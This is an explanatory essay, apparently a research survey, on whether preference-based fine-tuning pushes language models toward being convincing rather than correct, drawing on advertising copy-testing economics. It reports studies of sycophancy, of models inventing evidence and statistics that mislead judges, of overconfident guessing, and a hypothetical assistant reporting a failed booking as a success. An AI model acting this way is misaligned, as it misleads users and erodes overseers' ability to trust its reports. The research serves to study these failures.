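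Readers also stop believing claims that are too large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that readers who believe a letter expect the saving it claims and the rest expect no saving.

| Claimed saving | Readers who believe it | Average saving expected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 7% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 40% | 15% | 6% |

If people buy according to the saving they expect, the 20% claim wins. Disbelief keeps the claim from growing further, but only once it is twice the true figure. Disbelief can also hurt honest sellers. If a device really did save 40%, an accurate letter would lose to one that claimed 20%. Koslow argues in *Can the truth hurt?* that people may resist honest claims as a defense against advertising in general, even when they have no rational reason to doubt them.

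The amount of exaggeration consumers will believe can change. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) describes the persuasion knowledge model, a theory of how consumers learn to recognize advertisers' methods and become skeptical of them. As they learn, the correlation between exaggeration and response should weaken, and it could become negative. If it did, an advertiser that kept testing would remove exaggeration as efficiently as it had added it. However, an advertiser that tested only bigger claims might keep making them bigger, as Blue State thought the Trump campaign did with its match offers.

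Rhodes and Wilson (2018), in *False advertising*, model a market in which a policymaker can punish false claims, and show that such claims can still influence perfectly rational buyers. For example, in a simple made-up market, half the sellers have a product worth $100 to buyers, and half have one worth $40. Every good seller truthfully advertises "top quality", and the fear of fines keeps two-thirds of the bad sellers from doing the same. Three in four of the sellers who make the claim are then honest, so a rational buyer will pay up to $85 for a product that carries it. Buyers are right on average, but a bad seller who lies can charge up to $85 for something worth $40.

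The lie works because most people who make the claim are honest. Rubin similarly worries that partial enforcement of the law may lead consumers to overestimate how many false claims regulators catch, and to be less skeptical than usual.

Luck slows the drift but doesn't change its direction. If half of the variation in the measured results is luck, a correlation of 0.3 falls to about 0.21, and the winning letter out of 18 has 0.39 standard deviations of extra exaggeration instead of 0.55. The fuel claim would reach about 25% after ten rounds instead of 32%. Luck also slows honest improvements by the same proportion, so a noisier test doesn't make the surviving letter more truthful relative to its other qualities.

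### Counting refunds and repeat orders

In the invented example below, a firm mails two letters for the same product, one accurate and one overstated. Of the buyers who answer the accurate letter, 5% ask for a refund, and 30% of those who keep the product order once more. For the overstated letter, the figures are 12% and 15%.

| Counted per 1,000 letters | Accurate letter | Overstated letter | Letters per version for a reliable test |
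|---|---|---|---|
| First orders | 20 | 23 | about 37,000 |
| First orders net of refunds | 19.0 | 20.2 | about 200,000 |
| Net first orders plus repeat orders | 24.7 | 23.3 | about 250,000 |

The overstated letter brings in more first orders than the accurate one. It still does better after refunds, although its buyers are more than twice as likely to return the product. The accurate letter does better only when the firm counts repeat orders.

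Counting refunds therefore does not automatically protect buyers. In this example, refunds alone would reverse the result only if the overstated letter's refund rate exceeded 17%. The firm could also reverse the result by comparing the letters' profits. If each kept order earns $10 and each refund costs the firm more than about $7 in postage and handling, the accurate letter is more profitable once the refunds are in.

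The last column shows how many copies of each letter the firm must mail to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A firm that mails 50,000 of each will probably detect that the overstated letter brings in more first orders, but probably not that the accurate letter brings in more orders in the end, even if it waits for them.

The accurate letter won't necessarily do better in the long run either. If 25% of the overstated letter's customers ordered again instead of 15%, the overstated letter would lead on every line. The repeat rate could easily be that high if customers never found out that the claim was overstated.

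### Which claims can buyers check?

Economists sort product qualities by when buyers can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which buyers can judge before they buy, from experience qualities, which they can judge only afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are hard to judge even after use.

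One product usually has all three. *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014) gives the example of a restaurant meal. You can see the price on the menu and judge the taste once you have eaten, but you can't verify that the ingredients were organic. It therefore makes sense to judge how checkable each claim is, since a restaurant could be honest about its prices and still lie about using organic ingredients.

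| Type of claim | Example | When a buyer can check it | What should happen if the restaurant tests by sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | "Main courses from $20" | Before ordering | A false claim gains little, because diners see the menu first |
| Experience | "The best pasta in town" | After eating | A false claim wins first visits but loses return visits |
| Credence | "All our vegetables are organic" | Hardly ever | A false claim can win first visits and return visits |

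Rubin draws similar conclusions. Sellers have no incentive to deceive people about search qualities, and they can fool the buyer of a cheap product about an experience quality at most once, so the buyer's loss is usually small. He thinks regulators should concentrate on expensive experience goods and especially on credence claims.

Being fooled at most once limits the harm to each buyer, but a seller who can reach a million strangers may still do very well by fooling each of them once. A low price discourages exaggeration only if the seller needs the same people to buy again.

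Nelson thought that repeat business also made advertising informative. The maker of a good product earns more from each new customer, who is more likely to return, and so can afford to advertise more. Buyers who chose the most advertised brand would then often choose a good one. But if poor products are much cheaper to make, their sellers earn more on each first sale and may spend more on advertising than the makers of good ones.

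A single line of an advertisement can also combine types of claim. In "regularly $1,399, now $599", the $599 is a search claim, because the buyer sees the price before paying. The $1,399 is much harder to check, because it is about what the shop charged on days when the buyer wasn't there. Rubin regards sale prices as largely harmless because buyers can see them. He argued that no evidence showed price advertising deceived consumers, and that restricting it would raise prices. But in a later experiment by Staelin and colleagues, adding a higher regular price made people more likely to buy, which suggests that the regular price deserves more concern than Rubin gave it.

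It also matters whether people can check a claim before or only after they give the response that the tester counts. A reader could find out within seconds that a headline misdescribed an article, but by then Upworthy had counted the click. Skiers could see the snow only after they had driven to the resort. The same claim can therefore be a search claim for a firm that counts sales and an experience claim for one that counts clicks.

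People may not check a claim even when they could. *Consumer Search and Public Policy*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, cites several studies that found people did very little active searching even before buying expensive things like furniture and major appliances. A false search claim might therefore survive a test if few readers check it. This is less of a problem when buyers can see the truth without searching, as with the color of a suit.

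Using a product doesn't always correct a false impression of it either. *Evaluation of search, experience and credence attributes* compared people's ratings of products before and after trying them. Before the trial, a brand name raised ratings of experience and credence qualities but not search qualities, which fits the economists' division. Trying the product reduced the brand's advantage but didn't remove it. If advertising claims work the same way, some buyers of a product with exaggerated advertising will still overrate it after using it, and will order it again.

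### How much does the seller have to lose?

Repeat orders only discourage exaggeration if the seller expects to be there to receive them. Suppose a firm earns $10 a year from a regular customer and could earn an extra $30 this year by overstating a claim. The customer will leave if he finds out. If the firm has a chance s of surviving each coming year, its expected future profit from him, ignoring interest, is

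$10 × s / (1 − s)

A firm with a 90% chance of surviving each year expects $90 from keeping the customer, so it shouldn't risk that for $30. A firm with a 50% chance expects only $10, so it does better by overstating. The break-even point is a 75% chance of survival. Rubin's example is an established firm that plans to leave a market and uses up its good name by selling shoddy goods. A sensible customer would therefore worry more about whether a shop will still be open next year than about its past.

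This assumes that the customer always finds out. If he finds out only one time in five, the firm with a 90% survival rate loses $18 on average, so it too gains by overstating. For a pure credence claim, the chance of discovery is close to zero, so even a firm that expects to last a century risks little of its customers' future business by overstating.

Repeated dealing may still help a little. *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets* (Fong, Liu and Meng, 2018) models an expert who recommends and sells a service to customers who can't tell what they need. If customers deal with the expert only once, the market collapses because they have no reason to trust the recommendation. If they keep coming back, they can monitor the expert's honesty by turning down some recommendations, and second opinions make this monitoring cheaper. Even so, some customers get too much or too little treatment.

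The theory about reputation applies to managers who think about the future, but a copy test may not measure what they need to know. A firm that would never knowingly damage its reputation for a few extra orders might still choose letters by first orders, because those are the results it has. In the two-letter example, the owners could care deeply about the next twenty years and still mail the overstated letter.

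### Do buyers distrust what they can't check?

Buyers could protect themselves by ignoring claims they can't check. Exaggerating a credence claim would then gain the seller nothing, in the short or long run. Several studies have looked at whether people ignore such claims.

*Consumer Skepticism of Advertising Claims* (Ford, Smith and Swasy, 1990) reports an experiment with adult consumers. As Nelson's theory implies, the consumers were more skeptical of experience claims, which can be checked only after buying, than of search claims, which can be checked before. They were also more skeptical of subjective claims than of objective ones, which agrees with Hopkins's advice to prefer exact figures to boasts. But they were not significantly more skeptical of credence claims than of experience claims, although credence claims are the hardest to check. A prediction about experience claims for low-priced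 goods also failed.

Lantzy and colleagues point out a flaw in the credence comparison that Ford and colleagues noticed afterwards. All the experience claims were about product performance, but most of the credence claims were not. People may distrust performance claims more than other claims, which could have hidden any extra distrust of credence claims.

In their experiment, Lantzy and colleagues found that people did consider credence claims less credible, but they used customer reviews instead of advertisements. A reader may doubt a patient's opinion of a doctor's medical knowledge because they think the patient isn't qualified to judge it, which is no reason to distrust the doctor's own advertisement. Lantzy and colleagues also examined 158 real reviews and found more unsupported claims in reviews of doctors and mechanics than in reviews of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners.

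In the dissertation *Marketing Deception*, Serota (2011) gave people eight marketing claims and varied how many were true. How readily people believed a claim, and how accurately they judged it, depended partly on whether a buyer could verify that kind of claim before purchase. They weren't very accurate overall. The fitted line runs from 52% correct when all eight claims were false to about 65% when all were true, compared with 50% for guessing.

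Some sellers of credence services take advantage of customers who can't check their claims. Lantzy and colleagues cite field studies in which taxi drivers took foreign visitors on longer and more expensive rides than locals, and as many as half of the car repairs that mechanics recommended were unnecessary. Patients who weren't doctors also had unnecessary surgery more often than patients who were. The studies show that customers' general wariness isn't enough to stop such sellers, but these sellers dealt with customers face to face, so the studies don't show what a copy test would select.

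## How far does preference-based fine-tuning resemble copy testing?

Whether language models face the same pressures as advertisements depends on how closely their training resembles a copy test. The two procedures share a basic design, but an answer can improve in ways that an advertisement can't, and the people who judge answers are in a different position from buyers.

### What the two loops share

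Copy testing and preference-based fine-tuning both start with rival versions of a text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four answers, so they could read each question once and judge several answers to it. To train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 requests (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

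In both copy testing and preference-based fine-tuning, people judge a message before they experience its consequences. A reader orders a razor before shaving with it, and a rater approves advice on wine stains without washing a shirt. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who judges advice on the spot is relying on a prediction of how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can influence this prediction. In their shopping example, the assistant has a full list of each television's features, and the customer has to ask about them. An assistant that oversells a television can get a high rating from someone who will later regret buying it.

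Winners also influence the next round, though not quite as a control does. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its models about once a week for five weeks. Raters compared answers from the latest models. The researchers added these comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new assistant, rather than continuing to train the previous week's assistant. This is similar to an advertiser discarding the control each week but giving a new writer all the test results to study.

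The arithmetic for picking the best of 18 letters seems to carry over roughly to reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning changes a model gradually instead of choosing among finished drafts. Bai and colleagues suggest that their training changed the model much as picking the best of many answers would. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the two methods, with a "gold" reward model standing in for true quality. Reinforcement learning had to move the model further for the same effect, but the relationship between the training score and the gold score was similar for both.

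### A model can win by being right

A copywriter can't improve the soap an ad sells, but a model's answer to a question is itself the product, so the model can raise its score by answering correctly. This works only if the model can find the right answer and the judge can recognize it.

An experiment by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, shows how much this can matter. They used a task from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which a model chooses between two answers to a question about a long story and argues for its choice. Chandna and colleagues found that the original training code cut the stories so short that nearly nine in ten no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model scored the arguments without seeing the story.

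When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story to both models, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer language model, so they repeated the run with the stories withheld again, and accuracy hardly rose above guessing. Without the story, the model, like a copywriter, could improve little except the presentation.

### What raters know and what they risk

Raters work from written instructions, which shape what training rewards. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked their raters to consider whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. The raters put helpfulness first when labeling the training data. For the model's final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

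Instructions also have limited effect if raters don't check facts. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, though they could have found this out by clicking on them.

A rater panel can be very small. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 people produced some 80% of the comparisons, whereas even a modest mail test reaches thousands of prospects. The quirks of a few raters could affect everyone who uses the model. Ouyang and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because their reward models predicted the choices of new raters almost as well (69.6% of the time) as those of the raters they had learned from (72.4%).

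The larger difference is that buyers bear the consequences of a mistake and raters usually don't. A buyer who dislikes the razor can return it or never order again. A rater usually earns the same whether or not the advice works and rarely learns the outcome, so preference ratings include no equivalent of refunds or repeat orders. On the other hand, a buyer may badly want a hay fever remedy to work, while a rater has no particular wish to believe the answer.

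### How hard does training push?

Anthropic's raters made about 162,000 comparisons, but reward models score far more answers than that. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run at Meta with roughly 10,000 steps, 128 examples per step and four answers per example, or about five million answers in total. By comparison, Hopkins's publisher tested twenty-five letters on 25,000 people.

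The five million scores come from the reward model, though, not from people, and the model may give a high score to an answer that no rater would have liked. A copy test doesn't have this problem, because real prospects respond to every version.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) estimates how much improvement the human judgments can support. It finds that the gain in true quality, again measured by a large reward model, grows roughly in proportion to

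√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons. K is how far training may move the model from its starting point, measured by the average of the logarithm in the penalty described earlier, which researchers call KL divergence. If the number of comparisons is what limits the gain, going from 33,000 to 330,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 10%. If the trainer lets the model move further without collecting more comparisons, the model's score can keep rising while its true quality levels off or falls.

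The penalty for moving away from the starting model has no close equivalent in copy testing, and it can be very weak. Bai and colleagues multiplied the distance by 0.001, and the distance was typically below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. A 0.1-point gap changes a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Ouyang and colleagues used a multiplier twenty times as large. But while a penalty can limit how far a model moves, it doesn't direct the movement toward accuracy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, adding one brought no measurable gain in true quality at a given distance.

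Developers can do more by rewarding something besides approval, such as whether a model's program works when it is run. This is still a proxy if the check is incomplete. In their programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code, but counted a program as correct only if it passed every test, an average of 34.

The balance between rewards matters too. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added users' reactions with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. OpenAI believes the changes in its April 2025 update, including the new signal from users' ratings, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy).

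### Why raters and users are different judges

People often use "human feedback" for both raters' judgments and users' reactions, but users have more in common with buyers.

| | Buyers in a copy test | Paid raters | Users reacting to answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each person sees | One version | Rival answers to the same question | Usually one answer |
| Instructions | None | Written guidelines | None |
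| Whose need is at stake | Their own | Usually someone else's | Their own |
| Who bears the cost of an error | The buyer | Someone else | The user |
| What they can do about it later | Ask for a refund or stop buying | Usually nothing | Stop using the chatbot |

Users' reactions appeal to developers because they are free and reflect whether customers like the product. But Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argue that these reactions may reward bad answers because people like to hear that they are right, often react before the consequences arrive, and may be unable to see what the assistant did. Suppose the assistant tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. If the assistant reports success, the user may give a thumbs-up and discover the problem later.

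The people who react are also a small and unusual sample. At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, hearts that users could attach to an answer. Users gave them to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, often in emotional conversations or as a friendly way to end a chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

These reactions also come from separate conversations, so a heart may reflect the user's good mood or the subject of the chat more than the quality of the answer. Advertisers had the same problem when they ran two versions of an ad in different magazines. To measure how much accuracy is lost without paired answers, Han and colleagues randomly discarded one answer from each pair in a set of paired judgments. The reward model's accuracy fell by only 3%. But users don't react at random, so the loss with real reactions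 could be larger.

Users have one advantage over raters because they live with the results and can leave. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and cheerful people may both give more hearts and stay longer. Meta could have trained on retention itself, but Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to model. Advertisers had a similar reason for counting clicks instead of repeat orders.

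A model that stays accurate when trained raters follow guidelines may still become less accurate when the reward comes from users' heart reactions, so evidence about one group of judges can't settle what happens with the other. Some training is even closer to a copy test. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's AdLlama, which writes Facebook ads, with a reward based on click-through rates.

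### Five predictions

If selection by response affects models as it affects advertisements, five predictions follow. Here, "drift" means that training makes answers more convincing without making them correspondingly more accurate.

1. Models will gain features that judges like and that cost nothing to add, such as length and an assured tone. A wrong answer can have these as easily as a right one, just as any loan letter could carry a photograph. Models with little room to change may depend on them most. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied training without a separate reward model, found that small models and those held close to their starting point leaned more on simple features such as length. The prediction fails if training leaves length and assurance unchanged, or increases them only where answers become more accurate.

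2. Drift will be larger where answers are hard to check. A rater with three minutes can check a sum, but may not be able to check a claim about a long story. If approval outran accuracy by as much on sums as on long stories, that would count against the prediction.

3. Drift will be larger under users' approval than under instructed raters. A fair test would train two copies of one model equally hard on the same questions, one on each group's reactions. Equal or smaller drift in the copy trained on users' reactions would count against the prediction. That could happen, because users know their own circumstances and suffer from bad advice.

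4. Telling the model to be truthful will not stop the drift while the reward is unchanged. Telling raters to value truth is different, because it changes which answers they choose and therefore the reward. An instruction to the model may make its early answers more honest, but training will still favor whichever answers score highest. To refute this, researchers would need a task that normally produces drift, and would have to show that adding the instruction to every question makes the drift disappear.

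5. Selective emphasis will appear before outright falsehood. A rater may catch a false statement, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to catch, and the advertising record has better evidence for omission than for false claims. Researchers could save copies of a model at intervals during training and count one-sided and false answers in each. The prediction fails if false answers increase first. They might, because a copywriter who invents a fact risks legal trouble, while a model can produce an invented quotation as easily as a real one.

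## What do raters reward, and do models learn to convince rather than to be right?

Fine-tuning on human preferences can make answers more convincing than accurate only if raters reward something besides accuracy. Researchers have tested whether they do by changing how an answer sounds and counting the errors people miss, and by identifying which features of answers go with high ratings.

### Assertive answers

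Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. One hidden instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

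| Tone | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors in cautious answers at more than half the rate researchers did, but in assertive answers at about a tenth of the researchers' rate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, yet crowdworkers thought they contained the most errors.

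Judging from the percentages, the researchers checked only 50 to 60 answers in each tone, so chance could explain why they found more errors in assertive answers than in ordinary ones. It could not explain why the crowdworkers missed so many. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

The crowdworkers earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers. Their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. They could have looked up the facts but had little time to do so.

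In an earlier part of the study, a separate group scored 900 answers from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. When Hosking and colleagues varied the tone, assertive answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones and cautious answers scored lowest. Some of the penalty for caution may be a penalty for refusing, because the instruction to be cautious raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

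### Length, layout and refusals

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed a much larger set of ratings, collected in late 2023. The 1,396 participants first said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI answer, such as being factual or helpful. They then asked chatbots questions they had written themselves. Up to four models answered each opening question, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100, producing 29,347 ratings. The participants were crowdworkers, but because they asked their own questions, they resembled users as well as raters.

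For each of the seven qualities, Chen and colleagues devised a measure that a computer could calculate from the text. For "factual and informative" they counted numbers and capitalized words, and for "helpful and relevant" they measured how close the answer's meaning was to the question's. They also measured features the survey hadn't asked about. The table shows how the rating changed when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answers to the same question.

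| Feature | Did the survey ask about it? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 points |
| Relevance to the question | Yes | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Yes | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

Together, the features missing from the survey explained slightly more of the variation in ratings than the measures of the seven stated qualities. The comparison puts the stated qualities at a slight disadvantage, because counting capitalized words is a poor way to measure whether an answer is factual. When Chen and colleagues instead measured the qualities using other participants' opinions of each model, people did give higher ratings to models that were strong on the qualities they had said they valued.

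The median answer was only 57 words, and many of the longer ones probably contained more information, so the result for length doesn't show that people like padding. In their written comments, 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, while 7% asked for a shorter one. But Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were true, so length could have helped wrong answers as much as right ones.

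Participants also rated longer answers as more factual and informative. The density of numbers and capitalized words was almost unrelated to how factual an answer seemed. These ratings fit the mail-order motto about telling more, but give little support to Hopkins's advice to use exact figures.

### Agreeing with the user

A model can also win approval through sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic's raters had made for Bai and colleagues. A language model labeled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which was closer to the user's views. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, though no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than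 about six percentage points.

They then tested 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they prepared a bare correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and an answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer strong, they chose the draft that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored answers that agreed with a user's misconception above answers that corrected it without explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answers won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. So both forms of rating favored clear explanations of the truth, as long as the truth was recognizable.

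Optimizing for such a reward had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's mistake. But as Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, it repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on a piece of writing depended more on whether the user liked the piece.

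Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how the effect can go either way. For light training, the change in how often a model agrees with a user's false belief is roughly

(1/β) × p × (1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

Here p is the share of answers that agreed before training, and β is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The same reasoning applies to the best of 18 letters, where the drift toward exaggeration depended on how strongly exaggeration correlated with response.

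Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer one score and every correcting answer another. The table shows how often the model would agree after training, calculated with the exact formula instead of the approximation.

| Agreeing answers score | With β at 1 | With β at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point higher | 41% | 76% |
| Half a point lower | 21% | 5% |

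Heavier training makes the model much more sycophantic in the first row and much more honest in the second. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it agreed 1% of the time, the same half-point advantage would raise that to only 1.6% with β at 1.

To test how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The researchers conjecture that the bias toward agreement is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer.

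Some sycophancy comes from earlier stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, including versions saved before any fine-tuning. These base models already leaned toward an answer that someone suggested in the question, and leaned further if that person was a professor.

The results were different when the researchers objected to a model's answer. After the model answered correctly, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Fine-tuned models gave up more than half of the answers in which they had low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those in which they had the highest confidence.

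This habit appeared as soon as developers had trained the models to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then made the habit worse in one family of models and reduced it in another. Anyone who measures sycophancy only in a finished chatbot could easily blame preference training for something that began earlier, although the example answers may themselves reflect what people like.

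### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

A model trained on flawed judgments might still become more accurate overall. Wen and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that it can become more convincing instead, by having people judge a model's answers before and after training.

Thirty-five freelancers judged answers to questions about long stories. They had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide. Ten students judged computer programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

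The researchers trained the story model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of arguments about these stories, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users ask any question they like and compare answers from two chatbots. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

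| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three setups. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the last two columns only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first setup, judges reached the wrong verdict 42.9% of the time before training and 58.5% after, which is worse than random guessing.

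The judges' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the model often made up evidence that had nothing to do with its answer, or argued for one choice and then drifted to the other. After training, its invented evidence was more relevant and its arguments more consistent. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which convinced the judge.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on tests. One wrong program passed all four tests a student wrote for it, but only 26.8% of the full set.

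Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the model only for correct answers. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers increased far less than under the original rewards. This supports their explanation that the flawed reward caused the problem. But it doesn't show whether rewards in ordinary training are equally flawed, and that question became the central dispute.

### The missing stories

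In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the story experiments were unrealistic because the reward model was never given the story and the model being trained usually got too little of it to find the answer. The shortened text it received contained less than a tenth of a typical story.

When they repeated the original training, the model settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. It was apparently no longer learning to answer the question, only to defend that letter.

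In the rerun with the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but the language model wasn't the only thing that changed. The model also explained its reasoning before answering, and the reward model's input showed which of the language model's quotations matched the story word for word.

The model started at 49% on questions with two choices, which is no better than guessing, even though it had the story. Early in training, some of its answers ran out of space before they reached a conclusion, so part of the improvement probably came from learning to finish answers rather than from reading better.

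The critique has larger limits too. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups, the one with general preferences, because they had little computing power. They also had no human judges. The improved model was still wrong more than a quarter of the time, and the rerun didn't test whether people would find those wrong answers more convincing than before.

As a check, they withheld the stories again but kept the other changes. If the missing stories alone had caused the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, it should have returned. It didn't, and accuracy stayed close to guessing, so some other change must have helped to remove the pattern. This makes the original result look fragile, but it also means that the missing stories can't fully explain it.

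However, Chandna and colleagues counted a run as a failure only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. The original claim was that approval rose without a matching gain in accuracy, which would hold even if accuracy stayed flat.

The original team replied that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on them in full. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They still describe the result as unintended deception, but accept that people could debate where to draw the line.

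The reply is partly convincing, because people often judge answers about documents they haven't read. But the freelancers in the experiment had the story and three minutes to search it, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. The paper also didn't mention the cuts, so a reader would have attributed the flat accuracy to ordinary training.

The finding that people approved more wrong answers still holds for the models Wen and colleagues trained. But the story experiments no longer show that standard training on raters' preferences would produce such models.

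The programming result has held up better, mainly because no one has rerun the experiment. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read. With only ten judges, the increase in their errors was barely significant. The reward came from simple tests, so the result is evidence about a weak proxy more than about raters' tastes.

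### How often do current models guess?

These experiments used small models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures something related in leading models. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets the model say it doesn't know. The firm then takes the questions the model didn't answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. Leading models differ widely on this measure.

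A model can have a lower guessing rate and still answer fewer questions correctly. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, while another answers 20 correctly, gets 4 wrong and declines 76. The first has a guessing rate of 50% and the second 5%, although the first is far more useful to someone who needs answers.

Raters who dislike hearing "I don't know" may contribute to the high rates, since the ratings that Hosking, Chen and their colleagues studied show a penalty for refusals. But training on right and wrong answers can produce guessing without any rater. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains by guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the model should guess only when it is more likely than not to be right.

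The companies also differ in their data and training methods, and in what they tell their models to do when unsure. The test compares only finished models, so it can't separate these causes. A company could separate them by running the same test just before and just after preference training.

### How the first two predictions fare

Prediction 1 was that models would gain features that judges like and that are easy to add, such as length and a confident tone. There is good evidence that judges like these features, at least for ratings collected in 2023, but weaker evidence that training adds them. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

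Yao and colleagues provide the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Fine-tuning widened the log-odds gap between a model's top two answers by a factor of two to twenty. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four tests, and by up to 17 points on the fourth. The fine-tuned models typically gave their top answer a probability of at least 89%, well above their accuracy.

However, they measured the probabilities inside the model, and a model can be very sure of an answer while wording it modestly. Much of the change came from imitating examples. On length, Wen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer site wrote longer but worse answers. So Prediction 1 is probably right about models trained without any correction, though developers can adjust the reward for length and style.

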